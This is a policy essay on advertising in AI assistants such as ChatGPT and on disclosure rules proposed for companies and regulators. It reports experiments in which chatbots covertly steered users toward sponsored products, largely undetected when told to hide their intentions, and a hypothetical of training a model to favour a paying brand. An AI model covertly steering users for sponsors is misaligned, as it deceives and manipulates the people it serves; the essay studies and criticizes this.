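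EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ads are chosen. The ad system turns the conversation into a search for matching ads, and a language model selects candidates. After checks for relevance and policy compliance, an auction decides placement and price. All of this runs on separate models and code from those that write the answer. If that description is complete, OpenAI uses only the first of the three methods above, the labeled advertisement. Outsiders can't verify that the systems are separate, although they can see the labels.

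In February OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. By October placement depended on an auction. Money now has a formal role in deciding which advertisement appears, but an auction can still give relevance a lot of weight, so the change doesn't prove that the advertisements got worse. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The promise that ChatGPT's answers are independent offers little protection there, because the user is talking to a seller's chatbot instead of reading ChatGPT's own answer.

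By early 2024, Microsoft was selling ads in Copilot. Later that year, Google began placing them in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

### How far this matches the prediction

The authors correctly predicted that assistants would carry advertising. They also predicted that advertising would make the information worse, but ChatGPT's first ten months of advertising have produced no evidence that it has. A labeled advertisement below an answer is not in itself an attention rent, because it displaces nothing better. The money it brings in need not be a pecuniary rent either. ChatGPT still recommends businesses in its answers for free, whereas a seller who stops advertising on Amazon may drop off the visible page.

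O'Reilly also expected extraction to follow consolidation, but OpenAI began selling advertisements while rivals were competing hard and its audience was still growing, from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later. As with Amazon, slower growth does not seem to have prompted the advertising. OpenAI's costs are another possible explanation. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company took in $20 billion in 2025, spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing power, and projected $115 billion of capital spending by 2029. A company that sells advertisements to pay for a free service isn't necessarily earning more than a competitive return.

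Defenders of the theory can reply that it is too early to judge, since the theory predicts what happens over a decade and ten good months are weak evidence against it. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, writes that OpenAI's first advertisements looked "harmless enough" and closely resembled those Google had launched 25 years earlier. Google's advertisements began to dominate its results page about a decade after that launch. Battelle also notes that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying advertisements.

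### When the advertisement is part of the answer

One experiment suggests why keeping advertisements separate from answers matters. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labeled advertisements or unlabeled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabeled ones more highly. When they learned that the chatbot had been inserting advertisements, they called it manipulative.

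*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people picked a book from a large catalog, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Search engine users chose a sponsored book 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, compared with 61% for people whose chatbot tried to persuade them. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten people detected the steering.

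People may be harder to persuade about a mortgage than about a small purchase like a book. These chatbots were also instructed to sell, which OpenAI says ChatGPT is not. But the result undermines the idea that labels are enough, because a user can skip a labeled search result, while a chatbot that discloses a sponsorship then goes on to promote the product.

### Whether competition and subscriptions will restrain assistants

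Competition has already had some effect. On December 2, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a "code red" that moved resources to improving ChatGPT and postponed advertising, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The ads began ten weeks later.

Competition can also encourage advertising. Strauss and colleagues argue that a large, wealthy company can use an advertising-funded product to take customers from rivals that charge. Competition should restrain visible advertising better than hidden influence. Users can see a screen full of labeled advertisements and switch to a rival, but they are much less likely to leave over a slanted recommendation that nine in ten of them don't notice. If someone exposed the hidden influence, however, the scandal could drive users away.

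Subscriptions protect subscribers fairly well, because they give a company a direct reason to please the people who pay, but they may do little for everyone else. If a Plus subscriber leaves over bad advice, OpenAI loses the monthly fee, which is probably worth far more than a few clicks. Of the 800 million weekly users in October 2025, however, a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. Go subscribers pay and still see advertisements. A company that sells an ad-free plan also has a reason to make the free one a little annoying, because some users will upgrade.

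## What platforms and AI companies would have to disclose

US reporting rules don't require Amazon to disclose how much of its results page it has sold in each year since 2016, though it could easily do so. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose how often ChatGPT's users click advertisements instead of unpaid links, either. O'Reilly, Strauss and their colleagues want companies to publish figures like these before regulators try stronger measures.

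### What annual reports leave out

Companies listed on a US stock exchange file an annual report called Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company with several lines of business must give separate figures for any "operating segment" that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, profit or assets, but its managers have wide discretion over what counts as a segment. Strauss, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins criticized these rules in a 2021 report, which Mazzucato and Strauss summarized in the Gulf Times article *Big Tech must stop hiding*.

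A free product can go unreported because it has no sales of its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned at least nine products with more than a billion monthly users, including Gmail, Maps and Chrome, but its 10-K included only a combined advertising figure and a few numbers for YouTube and Google Cloud. A product with large sales can also go unreported if its owner is big enough. At a company with $300 billion in revenue, a product that brings in $29 billion falls below the revenue threshold.

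Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, is an example. Amazon used to report AWS inside a category called "North America Net Sales (Other)" (Fitzpatrick, *We'll soon know more about Amazon's cloud business than ever before*, 2015). It began to report AWS separately in early 2015. Amazon's total sales in the previous quarter were $29.3 billion (Fortune, *Data Sheet Friday January 30 2015*, 2015), so AWS could have taken in $2.9 billion that quarter without reaching 10% of revenue. Mazzucato and Strauss suspect that Amazon hid the full size of AWS from competitors for longer than regulators should have allowed.

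Apple doesn't have to disclose the App Store's profit because it divides its business by geography, so no segment corresponds to the store. Lowering the 10% threshold wouldn't change this, however large the store became. Mazzucato and Strauss therefore proposed requiring detailed financial figures for any product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue, regardless of how the company defines its segments.

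### The 2023 proposal

Financial figures alone can't reveal an attention rent, so a 2023 proposal would also have companies disclose operating metrics, the non-financial figures they use to run a product. Each quarter, companies would report the ad load, clicks on organic results and on ads, traffic sent to other sites, and total fees collected from sellers. They would report these for every product with more than 100 million monthly users, broken down by country and device.

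Companies would also have to provide a "monetization narrative" explaining how these figures connect to revenue. A policy brief from the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose describes the aim as covering the side of a platform that pays, the side that uses it for free, and the process that connects them.

The total of seller fees matters because a platform can move a charge from one fee to another. Yu's model predicted that Amazon would raise its commission if it stopped selling advertisements. Ad load would then fall to zero, which would look like an improvement, but the total would show that sellers were still paying. The breakdown by device matters because an advertisement that takes up a corner of a desktop page can fill a phone screen.

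The authors also considered direct rules, such as reserving the top places on a page for organic results. For AI systems, Strauss and colleagues want the amount of advertising limited and its quality regulated. They put disclosure first because they doubt that regulators can design good rules in advance without better information. The Flipkart experiment supports this caution. Sponsored listings did worse than organic ones in electronics but better in clothing, so reserving the top row for organic results might help people shopping for electronics and hurt people shopping for clothes.

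But waiting for data could make regulation harder, because a company that has come to depend on advertising revenue will fight harder to keep it. Strauss and colleagues themselves urge early action on AI because they fear that growing trust in assistants will make hidden advertising more profitable. Some direct rules also need little data, and regulators don't need four quarters of figures to require that people can recognize an advertisement.

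### What AI companies would add

Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to disclose any paid material they use to train a model or help it write an answer, and any paid links they send users to. Companies would do this in their annual reports or under their existing EU obligations. An assistant would also have to show users prominently which of its sources had paid. Companies would say publicly when payment affects the ranking of documents or the answer itself and, where possible, how much weight each ranking factor carries. These weights are easier to disclose for the retrieval step than for the model itself. Regulators could inspect the rules of the advertising auctions.

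The Social Science Research Council's *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) also proposes a standard log of each page an assistant retrieves for an answer, the page's relevance score and whether the answer cites it. The log would identify each page by a hash, a short code computed from the page's address or contents. A newspaper could compute the code for one of its own articles and count how often assistants used that article. An auditor could look for low-scoring pages that an assistant used ahead of higher-scoring ones, which might be a sign that someone paid for the placement. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already specifies how to label the steps such a log would record.

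The logs would have to be complete. The attribution study raised the suspicion that OpenAI had trimmed its logs. Regulators could compare a company's logs with websites' records of visits, but those records would not show when the assistant read a page from a stored copy. Disclosure would also be riskier for some companies than for others. Google owns both a search index and an assistant, and publishers could use its logs to demand payment. A smaller company might publish its logs to win publishers' trust.

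### A hypothetical assistant over four quarters

Suppose an assistant has 200 million monthly users and places labeled advertisements below some of its answers. All the figures here are invented.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (millions) | 200 | 210 | 216 | 218 |
| Answers (billions) | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| Ad load (share of answers with an advertisement) | 5% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
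| Clicks on advertisements (millions) | 10 | 21 | 35 | 48 |
| Advertising revenue ($ millions) | 20 | 42 | 70 | 96 |
| Pages read per answer | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pages cited per answer | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Clicks on cited pages (millions) | 800 | 756 | 670 | 567 |

Revenue nearly quintupled, but the revenue figures alone would not show why. The other rows show that each click still earned $2, so almost all of the growth came from putting advertisements on more answers. The figures would also help test O'Reilly's claim that companies start extracting value when growth slows. User growth slowed from 5% in the second quarter to less than 1% in the fourth, but the ad load had already doubled by the second quarter.

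Traffic to other websites fell by 29%, although the assistant gave 9% more answers. The assistant read as many pages as before but linked to fewer of them. Better answers that made clicking unnecessary would not explain the fall, because users clicked 2% of citations in every quarter and so were as interested in the links as before. If the assistant had dropped only the links nobody wanted, the click rate on the rest would have risen.

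An average ad load doesn't show which kinds of answers carry the advertisements. If 30% of answers are to shopping questions and those answers carry all the advertisements, their ad load in the fourth quarter is 73%. The 2023 proposal includes breakdowns by country and device, but for an assistant a breakdown by subject would be at least as useful.

Suppose in the third quarter a kettle maker pays the company to reward the model during training for recommending its kettles. The assistant then recommends them in 35% of its answers about kettles, up from 30%, but no figure in the table changes. A rule on paid training would cover the payment, but outsiders would struggle to catch a company that failed to report it.

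A company could create this kind of bias without a sponsor by rewarding the model for conversations that lead to clicks on advertisements. No one would have paid for a particular recommendation, so there would be no payment to disclose. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025) proposes that AI companies explain what they optimize their models for at each stage of training and which commercial incentives they build in. This addresses the most serious gap in the operating metrics, but it is also the requirement that companies could most easily meet with a vague statement about helpfulness.

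### Gaming, secrecy and targets

Publishing ranking factors would help people manipulate results. If kettle makers learned that an assistant favored pages with long comparison tables, they would add such tables to rank higher. That is a good reason to show exact weights only to regulators, as Strauss and colleagues already propose for the rules of advertising auctions. The risk doesn't justify hiding the ad load or outbound traffic, since knowing them wouldn't help a seller rank higher.

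Companies may also object that the figures are trade secrets. Mazzucato and Strauss reply that companies already use such data internally, so reporting it would be no burden. That doesn't address secrecy, because figures by country and device could show rivals where a product earns the most. Publication might also weaken competition. If three companies published their AI assistants' ad loads every quarter, each could raise its own and check whether the others followed. Giving regulators the detailed figures first and publishing totals later would reduce this risk, but journalists and researchers would have less to work with.

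Companies may manipulate any metric they publish. A company could lower its ad load by replacing two small advertisements with one large one, or narrow its attribution gap by citing pages that contributed nothing to the answer. Even a count of users depends on how "user" is defined. Elon Musk, for example, complained that bots inflated Twitter's numbers. Standard definitions and outside audits would help, as would reporting several figures together, since it is harder to make all of them look good at once.

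### Whether investors would act

Securities law requires companies to disclose "material" information, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) build on this standard in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, where they call on the SEC to explain which AI risks are material and to enforce its existing rules. They also want a permanent AI section in the 10-K and a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events within four business days.

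They base their proposal on a 2023 SEC rule on reporting cyberattacks, which followed guidance first issued in 2011. They say both the rule and enforcement have led companies to report attacks faster and in ways that are easier to compare.

To show that current reports fall short, they collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified the tone of the 7,440 with enough text and found 67% positive and 18% negative. This suggests that companies use the form mainly to announce good news, but the filings can't show how much bad news companies left out. The most needed comparison is with filings on other subjects, because announcements of new contracts tend to sound positive whatever they are about. Annual reports also seem to fall short. In 2024, 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk, but a separate study found that such warnings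 were often boilerplate.

A deeper problem is that investors and users can want opposite things. In the example above, a shareholder might read that the ad load had risen from 5% to 22% and buy more shares. Disclosure to investors would therefore protect shoppers only indirectly, and only if someone else, such as a regulator, a rival or a journalist, used the figures to restrain the company. Strauss and colleagues expect others to use them, since auditors, insurers and the press already get information from public filings. Bhaduri argues independently that antitrust enforcement needs help from securities law because Big Tech's power comes partly from its privileged position in financial markets.

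### Private companies and Anthropic's listing

These reporting duties apply mainly to public companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper. Before the JOBS Act of 2012, a private company had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders. The act made it easier to stay private by raising the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't qualify as "accredited" investors based on income or wealth. Employees paid in stock don't count, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to count the people who invest through these vehicles. They also want a limit on private fundraising, for example $1 billion over a company's lifetime.

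Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a company describes itself before selling shares, on October 26, 2026. It went public on November 19, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company listed this way must publish audited accounts, identify shareholders with more than 5% of its stock and describe its material contracts, then report every quarter and after major events. Anthropic has a lot to disclose under these rules because Amazon and Google both own stakes in it and supply its computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

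No specific rule makes Anthropic report its monthly users, how Claude chooses between sources or what the company rewards Claude for in training. It would have to disclose these if they were material to investors, and *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* argues that technology companies interpret that duty narrowly. Outside shareholders also have limited power to act on what they learn, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board.

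Anthropic is a poor test of the proposal because it has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that the company isn't building an advertising network. Its ad load would be zero, but that wouldn't rule out favoritism. Claude chooses which outside tools to call and which documents to retrieve, and a company could favor its business partners in either choice. Anthropic's listing also doesn't produce any figures about advertising in ChatGPT.

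### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a draft bill sponsored by Representative Seth Magaziner, would cover private companies because it applies to any company whose assistant has more than 50,000 monthly users. The draft is dated August 11, 2026, and leaves the bill number and committee blank. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

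The bill would require a clear notice whenever a commercial arrangement influences an answer, including when it causes the assistant to leave out a brand. It covers paid retrieval sources as well as fine-tuning data, which companies use to adjust a model after its initial training. An assistant could not present sponsored content as its own unpaid reasoning, and users could ask whether any answer in a conversation was subject to a commercial arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce the law, and injured users could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

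On paper, this covers bias trained into the model, which the operating metrics miss. But someone would still have to discover that bias, and the register of commercial arrangements that companies must keep would be internal. The bill defines sponsored content as the result of a deal with a third party, so it might not cover an assistant that favors its own company's products.

Its rule on fine-tuning data may also be too broad. If a third party supplied some of the data under a commercial arrangement, the company might have to put a notice on all of the model's answers, and users would soon ignore it. The definition doesn't specify who must pay whom, so it could treat an AI company buying a newspaper's archive much like a kettle maker buying a recommendation. The notice must state the type of relationship, which would help. But in the book-shopping experiment, a "Sponsored" label did not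 significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, so the ban on disguised advertising may do more good than the notices.

### Rules in Europe and the UK

EU consumer law already bans search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses, so the ban probably covers an AI assistant's paid recommendations too. But the law doesn't require companies to report regularly how many paid results or recommendations they show.

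The European Union's Digital Markets Act adds duties for services that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. They must rank other companies' products fairly alongside their own and give advertisers information about prices. They must also submit compliance reports and publish non-confidential versions. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026) says all the companies with a March 2026 deadline submitted their reports. These reports explain how a company is following the rules, but a quarterly series on ad load and clicks would be more useful for measuring attention rents. The Act can cover virtual assistants as well as search engines, but only after the Commission designates them.

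In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, although it is less clear whether an assistant's answer counts as editorial content. The Competition and Markets Authority can also impose ranking rules on companies with "strategic market status", which it gave Google in general search in October 2025. That decision covered the AI Overviews above Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant, so ranking rules could apply to a recommendation in AI Overviews but not to the same recommendation in Gemini.
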